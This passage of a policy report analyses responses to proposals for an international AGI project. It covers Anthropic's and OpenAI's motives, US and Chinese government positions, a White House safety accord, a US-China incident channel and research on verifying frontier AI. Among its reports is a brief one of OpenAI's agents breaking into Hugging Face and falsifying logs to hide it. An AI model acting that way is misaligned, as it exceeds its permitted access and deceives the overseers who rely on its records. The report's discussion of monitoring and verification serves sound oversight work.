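David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", or using regulation to protect established firms. Tests, audits and risk reports cost a small company roughly as much as a large one, so they take a bigger share of the small company's revenue. VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks as saying that large laboratories can absorb these fixed costs, but that the approach does not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

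This objection depends on which models the law would cover. Amodei's outline is for frontier legislation, and very few start-ups can afford to train a frontier model. If the rules applied only to frontier models, most small developers would never have to pay for the audits. The rules would affect a new company trying to catch up with Anthropic or OpenAI, and could affect all developers if lawmakers later extended them. Safety advocates want some rules for smaller models, especially ones that people can download and modify.

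Zvi quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for negligence even if they follow the new rules. A company that only wanted protection, or light and predictable regulation, would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

Some of his other requests would benefit Anthropic. He supports three bills to tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which would also hold back Chinese competitors. The Business Times reports that OpenAI supports the same bills. An agreement among leading companies to slow down could also keep newer rivals from overtaking them, and competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether such an agreement was meant to improve safety or to protect the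 companies' position, which is a good reason for governments to set the terms.

The timing has also aroused suspicion. Alberto describes one reading of the September essay, that it was a marketing ploy before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The second essay came two weeks after that sale, the largest in history. Anthropic's shares rose the day it was published, by 5% according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian report. The report adds that the company had warned investors it would have to balance safety with its commercial interests. The rise, which followed a fall the previous week, suggests that investors were not alarmed by a six-week delay, but it does not show why Amodei wrote the essay.

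Political timing may have mattered more. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders want an AI bill. A company that expects regulation has an interest in helping to write it. But Amodei was asking for binding rules in June, months before the election, so political timing cannot be his only reason.

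Actions the companies take at their own expense are better evidence of their intentions than the policies they recommend for everyone. OpenAI paused training in September, and Brockman says it also suspended a quarter of its production engineering projects during a push to improve security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Anthropic delayed its next model. These decisions cost the companies something, although OpenAI's came after serious security failures. Both companies have also kept releasing more capable models, and Anthropic launched new versions of Claude in the same month as the second essay. This behaviour is consistent with their claim that they want to slow down without stopping, but also with simply wanting to stay in business and avoid another embarrassing accident.

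An exclusive project would threaten these companies far more than any rules they have proposed, because it would take away their right to build their most valuable product. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports Sacks as saying that his side considers frontier AI too powerful to centralise and that Amodei considers it too powerful to distribute. Sacks's objection to centralisation applies much better to MAGIC than to Amodei, who wants several companies to keep competing under supervision.

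Company leaders would therefore have a commercial reason to prefer pacing even if an international monopoly were safer. Their arguments deserve careful checking, particularly the claim that companies can build superintelligence safely, which nobody outside the companies can yet confirm. The conflict of interest does not make the arguments wrong, and independent critics of a monopoly share the worry about concentrated power. The conflict would be weaker under MacAskill's plan because companies that won the project's contracts could do very well, although those that lost would have to stop frontier training unless the project gave them permission.

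## How has the US government responded?

President Donald Trump's administration rejects international control of AI, and Trump has said that he would "rather not integrate" with China on the technology. No American official appears to have commented on MAGIC or another exclusive project by name, so officials' statements on control and cooperation are the best guide to how the US would respond to one. Officials reject international control mainly because they want to keep the American lead over China, do not accept that an international body should have authority over American companies, and think the warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated.

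### The position before September 2026

Early in 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that the US "totally" rejects global governance of AI, as the administration had said many times, according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. He argued that adopting AI will not lead to a better future if bureaucracies and central controls obstruct it. He was discussing how countries use AI, whereas Bostrom makes a similar complaint about slow international organisations when discussing who could manage an AGI project.

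Kratsios was promoting American exports as a way for other countries to benefit from AI. He said that no country can realistically make everything AI requires, and that real sovereignty means "owning and using best-in-class technology". An exclusive project would also share the benefits of AI, but its members, unlike countries that buy from American companies, would have some say over how the AI was developed.

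Trump sounded more open to cooperation during a summit in Beijing in May. He said AI had some drawbacks and that "we're going to work together", The Hill reported. When a reporter asked whether this meant biological, nuclear or cyber risks, he nodded and said it could. He was supporting some joint work on risks, which falls well short of building AI together.

He also hesitated over rules at home, putting off an executive order that would reportedly have set up a voluntary government review of new models up to 90 days before release. He told reporters he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way" of the American lead, according to SCMP, a Hong Kong newspaper. Less than two weeks later he signed a similar order, which asked companies to share advanced models voluntarily before release, according to an article on Senator Banks's website (2026).

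In late July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Trump said that his administration was looking at controls and that some regulation might be necessary. He added that the government should introduce any controls cautiously and that the US had to stay ahead (Sen, 2026). At that point he was prioritizing the US lead, but he had not ruled out controls on American companies.

### Trump's speech to the United Nations

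Trump gave all three reasons in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September. He said the US "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI, and that whoever wins the race to develop it "wins", according to long extracts in RedState's *Trump* (2026), an article on a conservative website. He promised to encourage the technology without reining it in, but said the Department of Justice would watch it closely.

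The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) describes Trump's speech as a firm rejection of international supervision. That rejection covers an international inspectorate as well as an international monopoly on AGI. Before the assembly, more than 20 countries had called for binding safeguards on frontier models, but the US did not join them, according to Khaama Press' *Trump Says US Will Officially Rename AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*.

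The Western Journal's *Trump Attempts to Officially Give AI a New 'Much More Accurate' Name* (2026) reports that Trump answered the warnings by saying that the people who now claim AI will "kill us all" are the same people who predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. This is a weak argument, because a bad prediction about one danger is little evidence about another. The description also does not fit many of the people he was answering. Amodei, who had called for slower development ten days earlier, runs one of the companies that Trump wants to win.

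In the same speech he said that every major new technology brings challenges and that "we have to be careful", but he rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that countries should stop developing it or surrender control over its development. Hausenloy and colleagues start from that idea, so someone who rejects it has little reason to consider the rest of their proposal.

The speech also introduced the name "super intelligence" for AI, because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He made the change official in an executive order a week later. Under the order, the new term covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. So when Trump opposes international control of super intelligence, he means all AI, including chatbots. He has not separately addressed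 a ban that would apply only to systems far more capable than people. His stated opposition is broad enough to cover such a ban, but he might object to it less if it did not restrict the rest of the American AI industry.

### Kratsios at the Security Council

Kratsios repeated the president's position at the UN Security Council the next day and defended it more fully. He said the US had already acted to keep frontier development safe, so there was no reason to pause it or restrict it with new global institutions, as News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026) reports. These actions included working with companies to test new models and setting up clearinghouses for fixing security weaknesses, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He accepted international discussion of the technology, but said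 it must not "drift towards global governance".

He mainly argued that each government should regulate AI for its own people, and said that Americans' elected representatives would do so for Americans.

There is a good democratic argument against an international project: American voters can replace a Congress that regulates AI badly, but they would have much less influence over a consortium of many states. The MAGIC paper does not specify a voting rule, so it cannot show that they would have any influence. Intelsat for AGI would give the US most of the votes, but American voters would still have only indirect influence over the consortium.

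However, an American law cannot protect Americans from a dangerous system built in another country. If every government makes its own rules, as Kratsios recommends, every country's safety depends on the weakest rules. He did not explain how one country would check what another was doing.

His objection is strongest against a body that makes decisions for its members, such as MAGIC or a global regulator. It is weaker against an agreement in which each country passes its own ban and lets others verify enforcement, because the US would choose to join and could leave. But foreign inspectors would still need access to American data centres, which an administration that describes its policy as "permissionless innovation" would probably refuse.

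### "I would rather not integrate"

On 26 September, two days after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump told reporters, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." He added that a country in the lead does not "open it up". These remarks are the closest to a presidential answer on joint development, but Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) does not include the question that prompted them, so it is uncertain what Trump understood "integrate" to mean.

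Trump could have meant building AI together, sharing technology, or agreeing on common rules when he said he did not want to "integrate" with China on AI. His comment about opening up fits the first two meanings much better. If the US and China ran a joint laboratory, their researchers would have to share methods and models that American companies now keep secret. Common rules would require inspections, but each country could still keep its methods secret. Al Jazeera's headline describes Trump as rejecting combined efforts, while Reuters' *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* (2026) quotes the word he used.

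He was still open to some contact with China. The White House had announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents the day before, and in May he had spoken of working together on risks. His remarks are consistent if he was willing to talk about accidents but not to share the technology.

Taken this way, the remark rejects the central arrangement in MAGIC, in which the US and China might champion the project together, but not a project with allies. Under MacAskill's plan, China would not be a founder and the US would hold 52% of the equity, so Trump could support that plan without contradicting anything he said on 26 September. The plan would be much harder to reconcile with his speech to the UN, because American companies would still need the project's permission to train frontier models.

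He would rather not integrate because the US is ahead, so it is unclear what he would want if China caught up. By contrast, Kratsios's argument about elected representatives would apply whichever country was ahead.

Trump said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", called the fears about AI a hoax, and claimed that people who wanted to slow development were trying to stop American progress. Some American lawmakers and experts had hoped the summit would produce a major agreement, but Trump said he and Xi "didn't spend that much time" on AI.

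At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November, he said that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and anything else that would control or stifle it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He also called AI "almost completely good", but said it had some bad elements that people had to manage carefully.

If he meant this literally, he rejected every kind of international regulation described so far, including an inspectorate that would not build AI itself. He cannot have meant to reject all control, because seven weeks earlier he had signed an agreement on safety controls with American companies.

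### The White House accord

That agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is the administration's main alternative to international rules. Trump signed it on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. The companies agreed to four layers of checks, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

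- Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after deployment. It will pay particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that its models do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment.
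- An independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from the teams and the auditors, and make sure that the company acts on them.

Like MAGIC, the accord applies to training as well as finished models. But Hausenloy and colleagues wanted someone outside the company to be able to abort a training run. Under the accord, an auditor who found a serious problem would report it to the company's own board, which would decide what to do.

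There is also no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves. Audits could therefore be strict at one company and lenient at another, and a careful company could not be sure that its competitors were being equally careful. This is the "safety tax" problem again, and a voluntary agreement does little to solve it.

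Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no enforceable federal requirements. According to a report relayed by IANS, an Indian news agency, the government will depend on the companies' assurances until it can assess their systems independently. This criticism is fair. Kratsios told the Security Council that American safeguards made new global institutions unnecessary, but six days later the administration's main new safeguard was a set of promises by the companies it was supposed to restrain.

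The accord may still improve on what came before, because if all six companies keep their promises, outsiders will examine controls that some of them previously checked alone. The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, so the administration has not ruled out making them compulsory. None of this brings the US closer to an exclusive international project, because the accord involves no other government and assumes that private companies will continue to build frontier AI.

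### Dissent in Congress

Some members of Congress want to go much further. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to rein in the frontier laboratories, pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, VOA reports. She was responding to an essay about the approach of superintelligence by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who warned against handing society over to AI. Ansari asked how many more warnings lawmakers needed from leading scientists and engineers before they acted.

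Her demand includes both a halt and a prohibition, so it goes beyond the pacing that company leaders have proposed and is close to the ban that ControlAI now campaigns for. It supports only one part of MAGIC, because she asked Congress to stop the companies but did not propose that an international body take over their work. It is also one representative's position and does not show how many of her colleagues would vote for it.

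The midterm elections that month made some kind of AI law more likely. The Democratic leaders who want an AI bill will control both houses from January 2027 and can then decide which bills come to a vote, hold hearings and question company executives. Ansari wrote that action "can't wait until 2027", so she was asking the outgoing Congress to act before her own party took control.

The new majority will still have limited power over an international project. Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two thirds of each house. Only the president can negotiate a treaty, and two thirds of the senators voting must then approve it. A Democratic Congress could refuse to fund an international project, but it could not create one if the president opposed it.

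Congress has much more control over the domestic steps that might come before a treaty. As the MAGIC paper suggests, an American law halting frontier training could be the first step, although it would have to get past the same veto. The kind of bill Amodei has outlined seems more likely than a ban to win enough Republican votes, but it would leave frontier development with the companies.

### Would China keep an agreement?

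The national-security argument against an agreement is that China might break it and get ahead while the US restrained itself. Emily Feng, a White House correspondent, attributes this argument to Trump and his advisers in Kelly and Feng (2026), *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*.

The strength of this argument depends on how quickly inspectors could discover cheating. Suppose that the US is six months ahead when both countries stop, and that China secretly resumes work at its old pace. If inspectors discover this after two months, the US can resume work with a lead of:

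6 − 2 = 4 months

If they take eight months, China will already be two months ahead. A secret programme would probably be slower than an open one, because China would have to hide its data centres and could use fewer chips, but progress in algorithms is much easier to hide. The administration's fear is therefore reasonable if verification is poor, but it is a reason to demand good verification before signing and does not show that every agreement would fail.

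Feng also questions whether China wants to win the race that Trump describes. She says Chinese planning documents show that the government wants to develop AI and apply it quickly, but that building a model that could destroy humanity is arguably not in China's interest. This weakens the case for racing towards the most dangerous systems. But a government could sincerely want to avoid catastrophe and still take risks to prevent a rival from dominating it, and many people describe American policy this way too.

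Some specialists think a race would make the US less safe. Statements like Trump's claim that whoever wins superintelligence "wins" could provoke the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict in their deterrence paper. They favour deterrence, however, so their warning supports restraint between the two countries more than a joint laboratory.

Others want limits on particular uses of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but the two governments did not include this in any written statement. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he agreed with the principle but warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, and fatal mistakes would happen repeatedly until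 a catastrophic one forced everyone to reconsider. Inspectors have nothing to check in an unwritten agreement, so it is only a small step towards a treaty with verification.

The administration's trade policy also weakens its argument about China. It has approved the sale of some advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, under licence. Feng calls this a big tension in American policy, since the US is selling a competitor the hardware it needs to catch up. She attributes it partly to Trump's support for business and his closeness to technology executives, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Trump wants to keep the US lead, but he has been willing to risk some of it for exports.

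### What would the US gain by joining?

Trump's remark in September implies that the leading country gains nothing by sharing its technology with a rival. The same reasoning could apply to allies, which are even further behind. MacAskill disagrees and lists several ways the US would benefit from Intelsat for AGI.

The US has already found another way to get some of them. On 15 November, it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partner countries. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* describes the declaration as a framework for protecting sensitive technologies and strengthening trusted supply chains. The partners include some of the founders in MacAskill's plan (the UK, Australia, Japan and South Korea) but not the Netherlands, Germany, Canada or New Zealand.

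| Benefit on MacAskill's list | What the US can get without sharing control |
|---|---|
| Other countries share the costs | Private investors already pay. Feng expects about $1 trillion of investment in data centres in this fiscal year |
| Foreign researchers join | American companies can hire those who are willing to move |
| A secure supply of chips | Agreements such as the San Francisco Declaration, although the Netherlands and Germany have not signed it |
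| Other countries do not withhold machines or build a rival | Trade and diplomacy; MacAskill himself considers many of these threats very unlikely |

The first benefit is smaller than it looks, even without private investors. Other members could own up to 48% of MacAskill's project. If they paid in proportion, they would cover nearly half the costs but also be entitled to nearly half the profits. The third benefit is the most valuable, because the US depends on other countries for advanced chips and the machines that make them. It would be a much stronger reason to join if those countries refused to cooperate without a share of control, but so far several have cooperated without one.

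For a government that believes its companies are well ahead and mostly safe, these benefits probably do not justify giving up even 48% of the project. Trump's position is therefore fairly reasonable if he is right about how far ahead US companies are and how much danger they pose.

Trump exaggerates the US lead over China in AI. Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, rated his claim "half true" in January for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Experts and industry leaders told her that Chinese models were only a few months behind, although the US had a commanding lead in the number and quality of its chips. RedState supports Trump's claim by counting at least 4,767 data centres in the US to China's 376, but this is a poor measure of ability because one very large site can do more frontier training than hundreds of small ones.

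A lead of a few months would be enough to win a race but would give the winner little time to use it. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment work, but if the US were six months ahead and paused alone, China could catch up long before that time was up. The US could take the full year or two only if China also stopped, which would require an agreement, however much the US invested.

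This benefit matters only to someone who thinks a pause might be necessary. Trump does not, so his doubts about the danger explain his position more than his claim about the lead does. If another accident changed his mind, a small lead would become a reason to negotiate with China. The US would then need China to stop, but a verified treaty could achieve that without American and Chinese researchers working in the same laboratory.

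## How has the Chinese government responded?

The Chinese government says that countries should develop and govern AI together and share its benefits, but its main proposals include neither a joint laboratory nor a ban on frontier training. No Chinese official is known to have commented on MAGIC or another exclusive project. Judging by what Chinese leaders say about cooperation and access to technology, they would object much more to a project led by the US than to one that treated China as an equal.

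### An organisation without a laboratory

China's main institutional proposal is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China first proposed it publicly in July 2025 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026.

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is meant to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI's development beneficial, safe and fair "for the benefit of all humanity". Like MAGIC, WAICO aims to spread the benefits of AI, but the ministry's summary mentions no laboratory, inspectors or limit on training, and nothing in it would restrict what members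 build.

WAICO might later gain the power to set or monitor standards, although its members would have to agree. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight more countries joined soon after the ceremony, bringing the total to 37, while the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance.

The organisation's membership may matter more than its powers. Its founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. None of these countries is among the nine founders in MacAskill's plan. If both bodies existed, each great power would have its own international AI organisation, and neither could set rules for the other side's companies.

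UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Chinese President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. Xi described WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, the poorer countries that worry about being left behind.

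### What "jointly develop" means

According to a Greek report, InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), Xi said in a speech at the same conference that AI should develop as a symphony of international cooperation and not as one country's solo. He opposed stretching the idea of national security to cover AI, and putting one country's security above that of others. He also offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars.

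InfoCom reads the last two objections as aimed at American export controls, but they would also apply to a project that a few countries ran for their own protection. MAGIC's justification is different because its ban is meant to protect everyone, including China. Xi could accept that justification without contradicting his speech, as long as China helped to write the rules.

Wang Yi, the foreign minister, has come closer than any other senior Chinese official to suggesting a joint developer. On 23 October he said that China and the US have both the capability and the responsibility to "jointly develop and govern" AI well, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Taken literally, this is the opposite of Trump's remark a month earlier that he would rather not integrate.

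Wang probably meant much less than a shared laboratory. He went on to talk about discussing rules and standards that could apply globally, which countries would need only if they kept developing AI separately. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a June report from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also says that China and the US should work together on AI's development and governance. This wording looks like a standard diplomatic phrase, and nobody using it has described a project, a budget or a site.

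| Chinese position | Joint developer | Outside ban | Treaty with verification | Shared benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | None described | None described | A treaty, with no limits or inspections described | Yes, a main aim |
| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | Cooperation, with no shared project described | Not mentioned | Human control, with no way to check it | Training for developing countries |
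| Wang, October 2026 | "Jointly develop", with no project described | Not mentioned | Global rules and standards | Common prosperity |
| Xi in Shenzhen, November 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Coordination on safety risks | Not mentioned |

Xi's most consistent demand, which he made in Shanghai in July, at the White House in September and in Shenzhen in November, is that AI must always remain under human control. A government that took this seriously would have to prohibit the uncontrollable superintelligence that Miotti describes. But Xi has not publicly drawn that conclusion, and a company can always claim that its next model will be controllable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind's Hassabis endorse the same principle, and both companies are still building more capable models.

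### How the blueprints would look from Beijing

Chinese officials have not said what they think of the proposals, so their likely reactions have to be inferred from their stated aims and China's position in the AI industry.

MAGIC would offer China a leading role alongside the US and a share in the results. Trump's reason for not sharing is that the US is far ahead, and the same gap should make sharing attractive to China.

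Chinese leaders have much less reason to accept a halt if they expect to overtake the US than if they expect to stay behind. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China is close enough to the US to believe it can catch up, VOA reports. An analyst in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum at Stanford University, says that Beijing sees AI agents as a chance to leapfrog its rivals.

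MAGIC's export controls would give China a further reason to join, since joining would presumably end the controls it already faces. China would lose less by refusing, because much of what MAGIC would impose is already in place. InfoCom notes that Nvidia describes itself as effectively shut out of the Chinese market for data centre computing by the end of its 2026 financial year.

The threat will weaken further if China learns to make its own advanced chips. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because they were trying to build a domestic supply. He thought they were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, MAGIC's controls would still slow China down for some time. But Bessent was defending American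 policy, so he may have overstated how far behind they are.

MAGIC would also require Chinese companies to stop frontier training and the Chinese government to tell a foreign body who owned its advanced chips. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes the Chinese approach to AI as open-source, meaning that developers publish their models for anyone to use. MAGIC requires secrecy, so developers could not publish frontier models.

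Intelsat for AGI would look much worse. China could join as an ordinary member, but MacAskill reserves 67% of the equity for the nine founders. Suppose that China somehow acquired every remaining share, including those set aside for other countries that respect the limit, and that every share carried a vote:

23 + 10 = 33%

Even in this impossible case, China would not have the 33.4% of votes needed to block a major decision. It would also be outside the group of founders whose consent is needed for major decisions, and it would hold none of the pieces of the encrypted model weights or the kill switches.

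The benefits MacAskill proposes for countries that respect the limit might not satisfy Beijing either. One contributor to the DigiChina forum says that Chinese leaders already worry that American companies will develop powerful cyber tools and refuse to let China use them, leaving Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. A project with an American majority and a legal monopoly could do the same on a larger scale.

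MacAskill's concession to China is to leave Taiwan out of the founding group. Taiwan clearly matters to Xi, who raised it with Trump at the November meeting where he also discussed AI, but leaving it out would not give China any more control over the project.

The agreement that Scher and his colleagues proposed in 2025 would treat China better in this respect, because China would lead it together with the US and neither country would have a laboratory that the other lacked. But the long halt would be difficult for China. The Chinese government promises developing countries that AI will make them richer, and China's own AI industry was worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua. China could continue to work on specialised AI, but the government would have to give up its hopes of leading at the frontier.

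### Two accounts of one dialogue

The Chinese and US governments have begun talking about AI, although they describe the talks differently. Xi and Trump agreed to start an official dialogue when they met in Beijing in May, according to the Tsinghua report. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both governments were worried that terrorists and criminal gangs might misuse AI.

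On 24 September, the day Xi visited the White House, China's commerce ministry said that the first session of the US-China AI dialogue had already taken place, during trade talks in the US. The ministry's spokesman said the session was held under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

The White House presented the dialogue as a result of the summit. According to its fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the countries had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits. The next exchange was due by November. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents, but the fact sheet does not define an incident.

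The White House said both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". A few days later, a Chinese spokesperson still called the talks an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to the headline of Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The official Chinese report of the November summit also uses "artificial intelligence". The difference is probably harmless, since Trump's executive order gives "super intelligence" the same meaning as "artificial intelligence".

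The fact that the AI talks began inside trade negotiations may matter more. China could ask for access to chips in exchange for cooperation on safety, roughly the bargain MAGIC offers. But a tariff dispute could also interrupt the safety talks, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi as urging safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs. On this evidence, China is now more willing than the US to support international rules in public. China gives up little by doing so while the US refuses, because nobody is asking China to accept a binding limit or open its data centres.

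### Why an incident channel is far from a joint project

An incident channel lets one government tell the other when something has gone wrong. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the messages. He said one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country.

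The channel is meant to keep two competing countries from mistaking an accident for an attack. It does not require either side to reveal how it trains its models, as a joint laboratory would, or to accept limits and inspectors, as a verified treaty would, and it would not slow anyone down.

Even that modest purpose will be hard to achieve. A company can report only what it notices, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to VOA. The Chinese government may also answer too slowly, since an automated attack could be over within minutes. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. She says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the US until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days.

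American specialists disagree about how ambitious the dialogue should be. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes McGuire as wanting agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI and "modest constraints" on American AI. The article objects that this treats the dialogue as an arms control negotiation. It argues that even Triolo's suggestion of a crisis mechanism, with red lines for cyber operations and other dangers, is too ambitious for the next phase. McGuire himself thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. If so, an exclusive project isn't feasible for now, because it would require much more trust than any of these ideas.

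### The November meeting

Shortly before Trump travelled to Shenzhen in November, Bessent described a slightly broader agenda. According to a Vietnamese newspaper report (Minh Phương, 2026, in *Trung Quốc*), the two countries planned to share their experience of testing models before release and to set up the direct channel for serious incidents. Sharing that experience would go further than notification, because each side would learn something about how the other judges a model's safety. Bessent added that both countries would keep competing for the lead.

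Relations worsened on 16 November, when the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days earlier, Wang had again complained that too many matters were being treated as security problems, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026).

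Xi and Trump then met for about an hour on 19 November, and the accounts again differ. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says Xi asked for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks. It does not mention the incident channel or the understanding on military AI that Bessent announced the next day. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. Trump opposes "globalist" regulation, so he may have meant separate national rules.

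The military understanding would be progress if China confirmed it. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The understanding Bessent described is much broader, covering any "major military operation". It would still govern only how the two armed forces use AI, not how companies develop it.

It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange the White House had promised by November. Xi and Trump expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

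### What Chinese specialists propose

Some Chinese academics want much more precise commitments than their government has offered. In September 2026, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai and Melanie Sisson of Brookings published proposals for preventing AI from starting a war. Both are members of a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarises what each wrote.

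Jiang wants explicit red lines that bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants to protect critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare, and to set up a military hotline for AI incidents. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.

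These proposals borrow from nuclear arms control, but as reported they do not include an inspection agency like the IAEA. They would restrict what AI may do in a conflict, but not its development. Neither government has publicly endorsed them.

Jiang's most useful suggestion may be a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, he warns, the two countries could use the same words to justify very different amounts of machine autonomy. Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control has the same problem, since Trump could agree to it without either country having to change anything.

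*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) examines how to turn general goals for frontier development into concrete claims that another country can check. The Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong co-wrote the paper with Western researchers. An inspector cannot check a promise to keep AI under human control, for example, but might be able to check a claim that nobody in a given data centre trained a model above a set limit.

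The paper discusses three ways of checking such claims, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and says that they vary in maturity and need further research and testing. It aims to prepare for a time when more capable AI may require more ambitious measures. It supports work on the verification that MAGIC, an inspectorate and a prohibition treaty would all need, but does not choose between them.

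China's government has at least one advantage if it ever wants to negotiate such a treaty. The foreign ministry's arms control department, which handles nuclear weapons, is also formally responsible for AI, while the US divides the subject among several agencies. But the department works mainly on security, and much of what China wants from AI talks concerns trade. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told Global Times that the US must take concrete steps to address the problems its chip rules have created.

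Jiang, Lu and Wang Dong study international relations and security, so their work is weak evidence of what the scientists who build China's models think about binding limits. Their views also cannot be taken as the government's. However, their proposals suggest that Chinese experts can discuss limits and inspections openly with foreigners. A government firmly opposed to both might have discouraged such discussion.

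## How have other governments and the UN responded?

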